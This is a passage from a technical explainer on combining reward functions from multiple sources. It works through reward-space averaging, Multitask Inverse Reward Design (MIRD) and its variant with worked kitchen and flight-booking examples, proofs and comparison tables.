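$$\big(b\,\tilde\theta^1 + (1-b)\,\tilde\theta^2\big)^\top \mathcal{F} \;\ge\; \big(b\,\tilde\theta^1 + (1-b)\,\tilde\theta^2\big)^\top \mathcal{F}'$$

So $\mathcal{F}$ is optimal for every combination. If it is the only optimum under each input, it is also the only optimum for every combination. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' proof has a minus sign between the two terms of the mixture. This must be a misprint for a plus, since subtracting the second inequality would not give the result.

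The argument also covers soft-optimal agents with a fixed $k$. A soft-optimal policy maximises its expected return plus its causal entropy divided by $k$, and the proof still holds with that entropy term added to both sides of each inequality. For an exact optimiser, the weighted sum has the same effect as an average because only the ratios between the weights matter, but this isn't true for a soft-optimal agent. If two soft-optimal inputs both lead to cake nine times in ten, their average does too, but their plain sum doubles the gap between the weights and leads to cake almost 99% of the time.

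Criterion 1 is where the combinations fall short. Krasheninnikov and colleagues give the inputs (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), whose combinations all have the form

$$(1-b,\; b,\; 1)$$

The feature-by-feature set also contains (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). No combination equals either vector, because the first two weights of a combination always add up to 1. Rescaling a combination doesn't produce them either. Leaving these vectors out can change behaviour. In the kitchen where the inputs give cake, toast and pasta weights of (3, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1), every combination gives cake or toast a weight of at least 1.5 and pasta a weight of 1, so none leads to pasta.

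### A shared second choice can win

The combinations also fail the strong version of criterion 3, which protects each feature that the inputs' behaviours share. Krasheninnikov and colleagues show this with a single irreversible choice between three states. In a version with illustrative numbers, the features are the amount of cake, the amount of toast, and whether the food is nut-free. The first input has weights (1, 0, 0) and the second has weights (0, 1, 0), so neither gives any weight to whether the food is nut-free.

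| Option | Cake, toast, nut-free | Score under first input | Score under second input | Score under their average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cake | (1, 0, 1) | **1** | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: toast | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | **1** | 0.5 |
| C: mixed plate | (0.8, 0.8, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 | **0.8** |

The first input leads to A and the second to B, both free of nuts. Averaging the inputs leads to C, which contains nuts, as does the weighted sum with $\alpha = 1$. Among convex combinations, the result is C whenever $b$ is between 0.2 and 0.8, which happens in about 41% of draws with the Beta parameters at 0.5.

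The reason becomes clear from the choice probabilities. In a one-step choice, a soft-optimal agent with reward $r_i$ picks option $x$ with probability proportional to $\exp(k\,r_i(x))$. For the combined reward, the exponential of a sum becomes a product:

$$\pi_b(x) \;\propto\; \exp\big(k\,[\,b\,r_1(x) + (1-b)\,r_2(x)\,]\big) \;\propto\; \pi_1(x)^{b}\;\pi_2(x)^{1-b}$$

**So averaging two rewards is the same as taking the geometric mean of the choice probabilities they produce and rescaling the results to sum to one.** This is the logarithmic pool again, applied to choices instead of beliefs. A geometric mean is low if either of its terms is close to zero. A has almost no chance under the second input and B has almost none under the first, which leaves C, the second choice of both.

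The effect grows as the agent becomes more careful:

| Rationality $k$ | Chance of C under either input | Chance of C under the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.018 | 0.995 |

At $k = 20$, each input alone would lead to the mixed plate less than 2% of the time, but their average almost always does. The same formula holds for whole trajectories in a deterministic environment, but not exactly in a random one, because there the agent doesn't fully control which trajectory occurs.

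It's harder to say whether C is a mistake. If the two weight vectors are good estimates, C is an excellent compromise, since it scores 0.8 whichever input is right. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't rule it out either, because all three options are Pareto-optimal with respect to the inputs. But both inputs give nuts a weight of zero. Suppose two designers each watched their robot serve nut-free food and were satisfied. Neither had a reason to penalize nuts, and neither has seen what the robot does when the two rewards are averaged.

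### Where averaging works well

The tendency to find compromises is an advantage when the compromise is something a person might want. Each convex combination in the flight example gives dollars a weight of $-w$ and hours a weight of $-(10-w)$, with $w$ between 1 and 9. The flights then have these costs, and the assistant books the one with the lowest:

| Flight | Cost | Cheapest when $w$ is | Share of draws |
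|---|---|---|---|
| $9, 1 hour | $10 + 8w$ | 1 to 2.5 | 29% |
| $6, 2 hours | $20 + 4w$ | 2.5 to about 4.3 | 16% |
| $2, 5 hours | $50 - 3w$ | about 4.3 to 8 | 33% |
| $1, 9 hours | $90 - 8w$ | 8 to 9 | 23% |

The thresholds come from setting neighbouring costs equal. For example, $10 + 8w = 20 + 4w$ gives $w = 2.5$. The shares are for Beta parameters of 0.5. Every flight has a substantial share, so the assistant would ask Alice before booking. With a weighted sum and $\alpha = 1$, $w$ is fixed at 5, so it would book the $2 flight at once.

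Convex combinations only partly avoid the scale problem. Multiplying the second input by 100 doesn't change which trade-offs between dollars and hours lie on the line, so all four flights still appear. But it raises the $1 flight's share of the draws from 23% to 84%, and the assistant might then decide that the question is no longer worth Alice's time.

A linear reward that penalises money and time will never choose some reasonable flights, whatever its weights. For example, a four-hour flight for $4 is cheaper than the $6 flight and shorter than the $2 one, so neither is better on both counts. But a coin toss between those two averages $4 and 3.5 hours, which is the same price and half an hour less, so at least one of them always scores higher than the four-hour flight. Critch and Russell's geometric result relies on the same kind of mixing. Alice takes only one flight, though, and may prefer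 a moderate one to a coin toss between extremes. If so, the error comes from the linear form of the reward, and no way of merging the weights can correct it.

### Three or more features

With two features there is only one trade-off, and a line of combinations can cover it. A third feature adds a second trade-off, but the line still has only one dimension.

Suppose Alice also cares about changing planes, and the weights on dollars, hours and changes are (−1, −1, −9) in the first input and (−1, −9, −1) in the second. Under the first input, saving an hour is worth $1 and avoiding a change is worth $9. The second reverses these values. The true values could be any pair between $1 and $9, and these pairs form a square. The convex combinations cover only one diagonal of the square, where the two values always add up to $10.

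Suppose a direct flight costs $6 more than an indirect one and saves one hour and one change. Every convex combination values that saving at $10, so the direct flight scores higher under all of them. If Alice values an hour at $2 and a change at $2, she would prefer the indirect flight, even though her values lie between the inputs' on every feature. The assistant would not ask her, because all the combinations agree.

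The fourth method fills the square by taking convex combinations of the whole feature-by-feature set:

$$\theta = \sum_{j} b_j\,\theta^{(j)}, \qquad \theta^{(j)} \in \Theta^{\text{indep}}, \qquad b \sim \text{Dir}(\beta, \dots, \beta)$$

The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta distribution to any number of shares that add up to one. The members of the set are the corners of a box, and their combinations reach every point inside it, so each weight can take any value between its values in the two inputs, regardless of the others. Krasheninnikov and colleagues list this method as meeting criteria 1 and 2.

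The method covers the full range of each disputed weight, but when many weights are disputed it puts little probability far from the midpoint. Each disputed weight splits the corners into two equal halves, and its value depends on the total share each half receives. With $\beta = 0.5$ and two disputed weights, a half's total share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With ten disputed weights there are 1,024 corners, and the random shares nearly average out. About 95% of the draws for any one weight then fall within roughly 4% of the range on either side of the midpoint, so the method comes close to plain averaging. Matching the spread that occurs when only one weight is disputed would require a $\beta$ of about 0.001.

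Letting $\beta$ shrink towards zero leads to the fifth method, uniform points. Nearly all the weight then goes to one randomly chosen corner:

$$p(\theta \mid \tilde\theta^1, \tilde\theta^2) = \frac{1}{|\Theta^{\text{indep}}|} \quad\text{for each } \theta \in \Theta^{\text{indep}}$$

Sampling from this distribution takes one fair coin flip per disputed weight and never averages two weights into a value that neither source gave. The distribution includes every reward that criterion 1 requires, but it leaves out the intermediate trade-offs, such as the one that favours the $6 flight.

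Both methods that use the feature-by-feature set meet the weak version of criterion 3. If every corner leads to the same behaviour, the proof for two inputs applies to all the corners. Both methods fail the medium version, because a mixed corner can favour a different choice from the one both inputs favour. Suppose the only options are to serve nothing or to serve cheese and jam together. One input gives cheese and jam weights of (1, −2), and the other gives (−2, 1). The dish scores −1 under both, so both inputs lead the agent to serve nothing, as does every convex combination of them. But the feature-by-feature set also contains the mixed corner (1, 1), under which the dish scores 2. Uniform points gives that reward a probability of one quarter.

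The set can also bias the distribution towards one source. Suppose the first input rewards only cake, with a weight of 0.5, and the second rewards only toast, with a weight of 1. The four corners then reward neither food, only cake, only toast, and both. An agent that can make only one food makes toast under the last two corners and cake under one. Toast therefore gets twice the probability of cake, only because the second input has a larger weight.

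## Merging in behaviour space

Reward-space methods combine weights without working out what an agent would do with them, so two nut-free inputs can produce a plate with nuts. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), instead finds the behaviour each input leads to, mixes the two behaviours, and then looks for a reward that produces the mixture. It extends inverse reward design (IRD) by assuming that each input leads to behaviour in the training environment that is nearly optimal for some task, though the two tasks may differ.

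### The algorithm

MIRD produces its distribution one sample at a time:

1. Draw a proportion $b$ between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution with parameters $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$.
2. Simulate a set $D$ of $d$ trajectories. Each trajectory comes from the soft-optimal policy for $\tilde\theta^1$ with probability $b$, and otherwise from the soft-optimal policy for $\tilde\theta^2$. Both policies use the same rationality parameter $k$.
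3. Treat $D$ as demonstrations by one person with one reward, and fit that reward by maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), again with $k$.
4. Keep the fitted weights as one sample and start again with a new $b$.

Written as a distribution, this is

$$p(\theta^* \mid \tilde\theta^1, \tilde\theta^2) = \int p(\theta^* \mid D)\,p(D \mid \tilde\theta^1, \tilde\theta^2)\,dD$$

$$p(D \mid \tilde\theta^1, \tilde\theta^2) = \int_0^1 \text{Beta}(b \mid \beta_1, \beta_2)\prod_{i=1}^{d}\Big[b\,p(\tau^i \mid \tilde\theta^1) + (1-b)\,p(\tau^i \mid \tilde\theta^2)\Big]db$$

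where $p(\theta^* \mid D)$ puts all its probability on the fitted reward.

For Alice, the algorithm simulates a diner who has toast or cake each evening, then infers a single reward that would explain the diner's choices. It then repeats this for another diner with a different share of toast. With both Beta parameters at 0.5 and ten evenings per diner, about 35% of these diners follow the same input reward every evening, and the rest switch between the two.

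In a one-step choice, the simulated behaviour is the ordinary average of the choice probabilities, $b\,\pi_1(x) + (1-b)\,\pi_2(x)$, which favours options that at least one input ranks first. Averaging the weights instead gives the geometric mean of these probabilities, which favours options that both inputs rank second.

### Two theorems

Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove two results about MIRD. **Theorem 1 is that every sampled reward, when a soft-optimal agent with rationality $k$ plans with it, produces feature expectations between those of the two inputs:**

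$$\mathcal{F}^{\theta} = \alpha\,\mathcal{F}^{\tilde\theta^1} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{F}^{\tilde\theta^2}, \qquad \alpha \in [0,1]$$

The proof has two steps. If a share $\alpha$ of the trajectories in $D$ comes from the first input, the average feature totals in $D$ are $\mathcal{F}^{D} = \alpha\,\mathcal{F}^{\tilde\theta^1} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{F}^{\tilde\theta^2}$. Maximum causal entropy IRL then finds weights whose soft-optimal policy has the same totals, so $\mathcal{F}^{\theta} = \mathcal{F}^{D}$.

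The second step requires the mixture of feature expectations to be attainable. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) describes the attainable feature expectations as a polytope whose corners come from deterministic policies. A polytope is convex, so any mixture of two attainable points is also attainable. Finite weights can reach this mixture because soft-optimal policies give every action some probability, which keeps both inputs' feature expectations away from the polytope's boundary.

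**Theorem 2 is that, under the true reward, no sampled reward does worse than the worse of the two inputs.** Let $R_1 = \theta^{*\top}\mathcal{F}^{\tilde\theta^1}$ and $R_2 = \theta^{*\top}\mathcal{F}^{\tilde\theta^2}$ be the true returns of the two inputs' behaviours. By Theorem 1, the true return of a sampled reward is

$$\theta^{*\top}\mathcal{F}^{\theta} = \alpha R_1 + (1-\alpha) R_2 \;\ge\; \min(R_1, R_2)$$

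because a weighted average of two numbers cannot be lower than both. The true reward can be anything linear in the features, and nobody needs to know it. The argument uses the same property of linear rewards as Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who modelled an expert as maximising a linear combination of known features. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the bound the best possible one for following a reward from a merged distribution. It is also a modest one, since an agent that picked one of the inputs at random would have the same protection.

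MIRD meets the strong version of criterion 3 because if both inputs produce the same total for some feature, any mixture of them has that total too. It meets criterion 4 if $\beta_1 = \beta_2$, because swapping the inputs then leaves the distribution of behaviours unchanged apart from the labels.

### The nuts stay off the plate

The choice between cake, toast and a mixed plate with nuts shows the effect of the theorems. The MIRD figures for this example and the later flight example are new calculations from the soft-optimal equations.

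At $k = 20$, each input leads to its highest-reward option, cake (option A) or toast (option B), with probability 0.982, and otherwise almost always to the mixed plate (option C). With $b = 1/2$, the mixture therefore gives A and B probability 0.491 each and C probability 0.018. The three features distinguish all three options, so the fitted reward reproduces these probabilities exactly. Averaging the two weight vectors instead leads to C with probability 0.995.

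Here are the true returns for four things that Alice might want:

| True weights on cake, toast, nut-free | First input | Second input | MIRD with $b = 1/2$ | Average of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.60 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1.98 | 1.00 | 1.49 | 0.80 |

In the last two rows, where Alice cares about nuts, averaging does worse than both inputs, which MIRD never does. If she cares only about cake and toast, however, averaging finds the plate that offers plenty of both, and MIRD doesn't. MIRD is therefore safer if the inputs may have left out something that the behaviour they produce happened to get right, and averaging is better if the weights are reliable.

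### The fitted weights can be strange

If the fit starts from weights of zero, it ends at about

$$\theta \approx (-0.042,\; -0.042,\; 0.140)$$

on cake, toast and nut-free. The first input valued only cake and the second valued only toast, yet the merged reward penalizes both. The reason is that the mixture of A and B contains about half a unit each of cake and toast, while C contains 0.8 of each. So the behaviour that the fit has to reproduce differs from C in three ways: it has less cake, less toast and fewer nuts. The fitting loop adjusts all three weights in proportion to those differences.

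Other weights would fit the demonstrations equally well. Adding any multiple of (1, 1, 0.6) changes the scores of all three options by the same amount, so (0.058, 0.058, 0.200) produces the same choices with all the weights positive. The negative signs come from where the loop started.

This makes no difference while the options stay the same. But suppose the kitchen gains a fourth option, an empty plate with no nuts on it. The empty plate scores 0 under both inputs, the lowest possible score. Under the fitted reward it scores 0.140, while cake and toast score 0.098 each, so a soft-optimal agent with $k = 20$ serves the empty plate about 53% of the time. The weights (0.058, 0.058, 0.200) would still favour cake and toast.

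Krasheninnikov and colleagues saw the same tendency in their tests. When all ten trajectories show toast, the fit may assign negative weights to cake and dough instead of zero, and they report that this can happen even with a Gaussian prior centred on zero. This also matters for option value, because a planner that assigns some probability to Alice disliking dough has a reason not to make any.

### What the theorems need

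Both theorems require the fit to match the demonstrations exactly, which is difficult with a finite set of simulated trajectories. The average of ten trajectories differs by chance from the policies' true feature expectations, so $\mathcal{F}^D$ only approximates the mixture in the proof. Gleave and Toyer caution that, in random environments, the equivalence between matching features and maximising likelihood assumes that the demonstrated transitions follow the environment's real probabilities, which is only approximately true of a finite sample.

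Sometimes no finite weights match the sample. If the diner has toast on all ten evenings, raising the weight on toast always makes the data a little more probable, and the loop never settles. A Gaussian prior centred on zero with variance $\sigma^2$ stops it, but the fit then comes to rest where

$$\mathcal{F}^{D} - \mathcal{F}^{\theta} = \frac{\theta}{k\,d\,\sigma^2}$$

and no longer where the gap is zero. The gap shrinks as the number of trajectories grows. In a small environment one can avoid both problems by computing $\mathcal{F}^{\tilde\theta^1}$ and $\mathcal{F}^{\tilde\theta^2}$ exactly, mixing them with proportion $b$, and fitting to the result, since the fitting loop uses the demonstrations only through their feature totals.

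Theorem 2 also requires the true reward to be linear in the same features. Suppose a robot can serve zero, one or two cakes, and the only feature is the number of cakes. One input reward leads it to serve none and the other leads it to serve two. An equal mixture of the two averages one cake, and the reward that reproduces this average has zero weight on the feature, so the merged agent serves zero, one or two cakes equally often. If Alice has two children who will fight over a single cake but are content with none or two, either input is almost harmless, while the merged reward causes a fight a third of the time. The average number of cakes matches, as Theorem 1 requires, but Alice's true reward isn't linear in that number.

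Finally, the agent must plan with the same rationality that was used in the fit. At $k = 2$, the policies for the two inputs are much noisier, and each chooses C with probability 0.37. Their half-and-half mixture chooses A and B with probability 0.31 each and C with probability 0.37, so C is the most likely choice. When the fit again starts from zero, the weights are about (0.021, 0.021, −0.070), so the merged reward now penalizes food for being nut-free.

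A soft-optimal agent with $k = 2$ still behaves as Theorem 1 requires and serves nut-free food 63% of the time, as it would under either input. However, an agent that optimises the fitted weights exactly always serves C, which contains nuts, whereas it would never serve nuts if it optimised either input exactly. If Alice cares only about nuts, the return falls to 0, although the worse input earns 0.63 with soft planning and 1 with exact planning.

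Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that soft value iteration comes arbitrarily close to ordinary value iteration as $k$ grows. In this example, an exact optimiser of the half-and-half reward avoids C once $k$ is above about 3.3. But the option-value planner in their tests uses ordinary value iteration, so the theorems don't strictly apply to it.

A low $k$ also brings back the scale problem. If one input gives cake a weight of 0.1 and the other gives toast a weight of 1, then at $k = 1$ the first input leads to cake only 52% of the time, while the second leads to toast 73% of the time. An equal mixture of the two gives 40% cake and 60% toast. At $k = 100$ the mixture is almost exactly 50:50. So behaviour doesn't depend on the scale of the weights only if $k$ is large enough for both inputs to produce decisive behaviour.

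Theorem 2's guarantee is also limited to an agent that follows one sampled reward, and does not extend to one that maximises the average of many samples. Suppose half the samples in the three-option example have $b = 1$ and the other half $b = 0$. The fitted rewards then reproduce the inputs' behaviour, and averaging them has the same effect as averaging the inputs, so at $k = 20$ the agent chooses C. If $b$ instead follows a Beta distribution with both parameters at 0.5 and the feature expectations are exact, the average favours A and B. The spread of the reward distribution still helps protect options, but acting on its average can undo the benefit of mixing behaviours.

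### A traveller who likes delays

Averaging worked well in the flight example, but the example is much harder for MIRD. The one-hour flight for $9 is best under one input reward function, and the nine-hour flight for $1 is best under the other. At $k = 1$, a traveller following either reward function chooses its best flight more than 99% of the time. With $b = 1/2$, MIRD therefore has to explain a traveller who takes the cheapest flight on half of their trips and the fastest on the other half, and hardly ever takes a flight in between.

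On average this traveller pays $5 and spends five hours in the air. The $2 flight takes the same time and costs $3 less. Under any reward that penalises both money and time, the $2 flight scores higher than the average of the two extremes. A soft-optimal traveller with such a reward would choose the $2 flight at least as often as the less popular extreme.

The only weights that match the traveller's averages are about

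$$\theta \approx (+2.3,\; +2.3)$$

so the merged reward favours high prices and long flights. It gives both extreme flights a score of about 23, the $6 flight 18 and the $2 flight 16, and the two flights in the middle together make up only about 0.6% of choices. The starting point of the fit isn't to blame this time, because no other weights match. Nor does the problem depend on an even split. For a traveller who takes the fast flight on one trip in ten, the weights are about +1.6 per dollar and +1.9 per hour.

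MIRD has therefore lost the intermediate trade-offs that criterion 2 requires. An assistant choosing questions with this distribution would ask Alice whether she prefers the cheapest flight or the fastest, and would have little reason to mention the two compromises. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that MIRD fails criterion 2 when the inputs conflict on more than one feature. Theorem 2 does not help here. The traveller's average trip scores about −50 under each input, while the $2 flight scores −47 under the first and −23 under the second. The average trip is therefore worse than the $2 flight whichever input is right, although it still scores well above the roughly −82 that each input's policy would earn if the other input were the true reward.

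The positive weights are dangerous in a new environment. If the airline adds a 20-hour flight for $20, the fitted reward scores it at about 90 and the assistant books it, even though both original inputs score it at −200. A designer who knows that Alice dislikes both cost and delay could forbid positive weights, but then no permitted reward would match the traveller, and Theorem 1 would no longer hold.

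The fitted reward is best understood as a compact description of some behaviour in one environment. It may not plausibly describe what anyone wants, so MIRD suits an agent that will stay in the same environment, such as one kitchen or one set of flights. Transferring its rewards to other environments would require further constraints on the weights or a fit that uses several environments at once.

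### Mixing the whole feature-by-feature set

MIRD also fails criterion 1, because the other rewards in the feature-by-feature set usually produce behaviours that don't lie on the line between the behaviours of the two input rewards. If neither input reward leads the agent to make pasta, no simulated trajectory contains any, and no fitted reward gives the agent a reason to protect the ingredients.

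Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore propose a variant, MIRD independent features (MIRD-IF), that changes only where the trajectories come from. It draws a list of shares $b_1, b_2, \dots$ from a Dirichlet distribution, one for each member of the set, and picks a member for each trajectory according to those shares. It then fits one reward to the whole set of trajectories, as before. The merged feature expectations become

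$$\mathcal{F}^{\theta} = \sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathcal{F}^{\theta^{(j)}}, \qquad \theta^{(j)} \in \Theta^{\text{indep}}$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the share of trajectories from member $j$.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues say that MIRD-IF meets criteria 1 and 2. It meets only the version of criterion 1 that applies to an unchanged environment, because its rewards reproduce each member's behaviour but needn't include the members themselves.

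The flight example supports the claim about criterion 2. Both of the set's mixed members favour the $2 flight. A traveller who alternates between the $2 and $9 flights can have weights of about −0.18 per dollar and −0.35 per hour, which have sensible signs. The $6 flight scores highest under these weights, although no member of the set favours it. But MIRD-IF doesn't eliminate the strange rewards, since sets that consist mostly of the two extreme flights still lead to positive weights.

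The price is a weaker guarantee. The proof of Theorem 2 carries over, but the minimum is now over every member of the set:

$$\theta^{*\top}\mathcal{F}^{\theta} \;\ge\; \min_{\theta^{(j)} \in \Theta^{\text{indep}}} \theta^{*\top}\mathcal{F}^{\theta^{(j)}}$$

A mixed member can be much worse than both inputs. In the cheese-and-jam example, both inputs lead the agent to serve nothing, which is worth 0, but one mixed member leads it to serve a dish worth −1 under both inputs. MIRD-IF includes trajectories from that member, so it meets only the weak version of criterion 3.

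The set also doubles in size with every feature on which the inputs disagree. This adds planning work, because each member that appears in the simulated trajectories needs its own policy. It also makes the samples more alike. With the Dirichlet parameters at 0.5 and ten trajectories per sample, all ten come from a single member about 6% of the time when the inputs disagree on two features, but almost never when they disagree on ten. In the latter case, each simulated person is a blend of about ten different members, so the behaviour of the true reward is unlikely to appear on its own, even if the set contains that reward. Lower Dirichlet parameters would reduce this blending. As they approach zero, each sample comes from one member, and MIRD-IF becomes a behavioural version of the uniform points method.

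### One round of IRL for every sample

The reward-space methods need only arithmetic, while MIRD needs a full run of IRL for each sample, and every step of that run requires solving a planning problem. If a run takes 200 steps, 100 samples require solving 20,000 planning problems. This is easy in a small grid world, but not in an environment where solving one takes hours.

When the feature expectations are exact, the reward that plain MIRD fits from a given starting point depends only on $b$, so the whole distribution lies along one curve in weight space. As a shortcut, one could fit rewards at perhaps twenty values of $b$, starting each fit from the previous result, and interpolate between them. This doesn't work for MIRD-IF, which has too many shares for its rewards to lie along a single curve.

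Basic maximum causal entropy IRL also needs known dynamics, few enough states to enumerate, and linear rewards. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest replacing it with an existing deep IRL algorithm, which represents the reward as a neural network and learns from simulation. They warn that running such an algorithm once per sample could take too much computation to be practical, and propose using Bayesian neural networks to represent the whole distribution at once. MAVRL, a more recent method by Baur and colleagues, represents a whole distribution with neural networks, but it would need a different training objective to represent MIRD's mixtures.

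MIRD's proofs would also fail with deep IRL, because both theorems depend on feature matching. Gleave and Toyer note that the feature-matching justification doesn't hold for non-linear rewards, although deep IRL still seems to work well in practice.

Early experiments suggest a further difficulty when the best behaviour varies between episodes. In *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Habryka (2018) tested adversarial IRL, a deep method that trains a reward network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's. A car had to reach a flag on one of two mountains and avoid the decoy flag on the other. When the right flag was always on the same side, the method found a near-optimal solution. When the side changed between episodes, it couldn't do so reliably even after 100 demonstrations. They concluded that adversarial IRL seems to work well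 only when there is one kind of best trajectory.

MIRD's simulated sets usually contain two kinds of trajectory, because that is how it represents the conflict between its inputs. The comparison isn't exact, since the car could see where both flags were, while nothing in Alice's kitchen shows which input produced a given trajectory. If anything, this probably makes MIRD's data harder to fit. Gleave and Habryka also found that the learned reward often overfitted to the policy trained alongside it, and a new policy trained on that reward usually failed. MIRD would be particularly vulnerable to this overfitting because it keeps only the reward and leaves the planning to another algorithm.

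Other extensions look easier. MIRD uses an input reward only to generate trajectories, so a policy could take its place. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest using a policy obtained by imitation learning, which copies a demonstrator without inferring a reward, or even adding recorded trajectories directly. For example, one could mix ten evenings of Alice's real choices with ten simulated evenings based on her words. This would skip one stage of inference and its errors, but the recorded choices would include her weak moments unfiltered.

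### Multi-task and meta IRL

MIRD resembles multi-task IRL in its name and its mixed demonstrations, but it has a different aim. Multi-task IRL tries to recover a reward for each task from demonstrations of several tasks. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) gave an early Bayesian formulation that covers both experts solving different tasks and experts solving the same task differently. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a central difficulty is that the number of rewards, and which trajectory belongs to which reward, may be unknown. Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, combined maximum entropy IRL with a clustering method that doesn't fix the number of groups in advance. They tested it on a simulated robot learning onion sorting from an expert who had several ways of finding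 and removing the blemished onions.

When the tasks have labels, an algorithm can use the similarities between them. Gleave and Habryka fitted a separate reward for each task and added a penalty that pulled each set of weights towards the average. In their grid world, one task rewarded silver, another gold and a third both. Given 1,000 demonstrations of each of the other two tasks, their method needed only two demonstrations of the remaining task to find a near-optimal policy in all five runs. Ordinary IRL needed at least 50, even in its best run.

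The comparison also included a baseline that fitted one reward to the pooled demonstrations from all three tasks, which is close to a single sample of MIRD. This baseline did well for someone who wanted both metals but never achieved a positive return for someone who wanted only one. A single pooled reward therefore can't replace knowing which input is right, and MIRD needs to draw many samples with different proportions to allow for either being right.

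Meta IRL learns something the tasks have in common. *Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis* (2017) assumes that a person's reward in each task is a variation on one baseline reward. Gleave and Habryka also tried learning a starting point from which a reward network could adapt quickly to a new task. In *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (2024), the algorithm is given the reward for each expert's task and learns only a shared "common sense" reward that it adds to the given one. Training on a wide variety of tasks was key to learning the shared reward.

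MIRD resembles meta IRL in fitting one reward to trajectories with different origins. Krasheninnikov and colleagues list three differences: MIRD takes reward functions as inputs instead of demonstrations, it returns a full distribution, and it allows for misspecified inputs. The assumption of a single reward matters in the flight example, where the traveller alternates between extremes. A multi-task algorithm could model the traveller as two people, one in a hurry and one short of money, who both dislike paying and waiting. MIRD has to fit the same trips with one set of weights, so it infers a traveller who enjoys paying and waiting.

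## How the methods compare

Krasheninnikov and colleagues rated seven merging methods against the four criteria, partly by proof and partly by argument. "Yes" means the method should meet the criterion for any two inputs.

| Method | 1: feature-by-feature set | 2: trade-offs in between | 3: strong | 3: medium | 3: weak | 4: balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
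| Gaussian | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Convex combinations of the inputs | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Roughly |
| Convex combinations of the feature-by-feature set | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Roughly |
| Uniform points | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| MIRD | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A method marked "no" on a criterion can still do well in some cases. For example, convex combinations of the inputs cover every trade-off when there are only two features, as with the flights. No method has a "yes" for both criterion 1 and the strong version of criterion 3, since the two can conflict. Only MIRD meets the strong version. MIRD-IF and uniform points differ only on criterion 2 among the criteria, but uniform points needs no planning.

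### A kitchen where nothing can be undone

Krasheninnikov and colleagues built a small grid world called Cooking to see what these marks mean in practice. Its features count jars of flour, pieces of dough, cakes, avocado toasts and servings of pasta. At each step the agent can move, cook or do nothing, and it can cook only when it is to the left of flour or dough. As in the earlier pasta example, flour becomes either pasta or dough, dough becomes cake or toast, and no step is reversible.

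The agent used the option-value planner, which subtracts the expected loss of attainable value from each action's value. The discount factor was 0.98 and the penalty weight $\lambda$ was 1, except in the last test. The Beta and Dirichlet parameters were all 0.5. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran every test with five random seeds.

"Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources" judged each method by whether the agent behaved as the criterion required. The tests include no true reward, so they don't measure how well the agent's behaviour would have served Alice. They also don't check MIRD's two theorems, because the theorems assume soft planning and the planner optimised exactly. Each test combined only two reward functions, and the agent knew exactly what every action would do.

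### Reading preferences from the state of a room

In one test, an input came from reward learning by simulating the past (RLSP). *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) introduced this method, which builds on the observation that a robot usually starts work in a place people have already arranged to suit themselves. For example, if a vase in the middle of a busy room is intact, people have probably been walking around it.

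The method treats the state the robot first sees, $s_0$, as the last frame of a demonstration whose earlier frames are missing. It assumes that Alice has been acting soft-optimally for $T$ steps, and adds up the probability of every past that could have led to $s_0$:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

It then looks for the weights that make $s_0$ most probable, usually with a Gaussian prior on the weights. The gradient has a convenient form:

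$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau} p(\tau \mid s_0, \theta)\,\nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

Each term on the right is the update that maximum causal entropy IRL would make if $\tau$ were a real demonstration. RLSP therefore averages these updates over every possible past, according to how probable each past is given $s_0$ and the current reward weights.

Suppose Alice would have broken the vase 80% of the time if she didn't care about it, and 5% of the time if she did. An intact vase then favours the hypothesis that she cares by 0.95 to 0.20, or nearly 5 to 1. If her route never went near the vase, it would be intact either way, so the robot would learn nothing about whether she cares.

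In Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, RLSP led to the desired behaviour in five of six test cases when the robot knew where Alice had started. In one of these, the robot had to infer from apples in a basket that it should pick more. In the sixth case, the robot walked through a vase that was far from Alice's path. Giving the robot less information, in the form of a uniform prior over Alice's starting state, fixed this because the robot then also considered pasts in which she would have had to avoid the vase.

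The method can also infer the wrong preferences from the state of a room. If the robot assumes that Alice has been at work for 100 steps and finds only two apples in the basket, it concludes that she doesn't care much about apples, but she may have only just started. Merging is meant to handle this kind of misspecification.

RLSP also creates a merging problem. A reward inferred from the current state tends to favour keeping things as they are, while people usually give a robot instructions because they want something to change. Shah and colleagues dealt with this by adding the inferred reward to a specified one. They also tried using the specified reward as the centre of a Gaussian prior for the inference, which looks more principled but assumes that the two rewards are probably similar. The two methods performed about equally well in three environments, with some evidence that adding was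 slightly more robust. Shah and Krasheninnikov also worked on the 2021 comparison, which takes up the question this earlier work left open.

### Save the flour or make the dough

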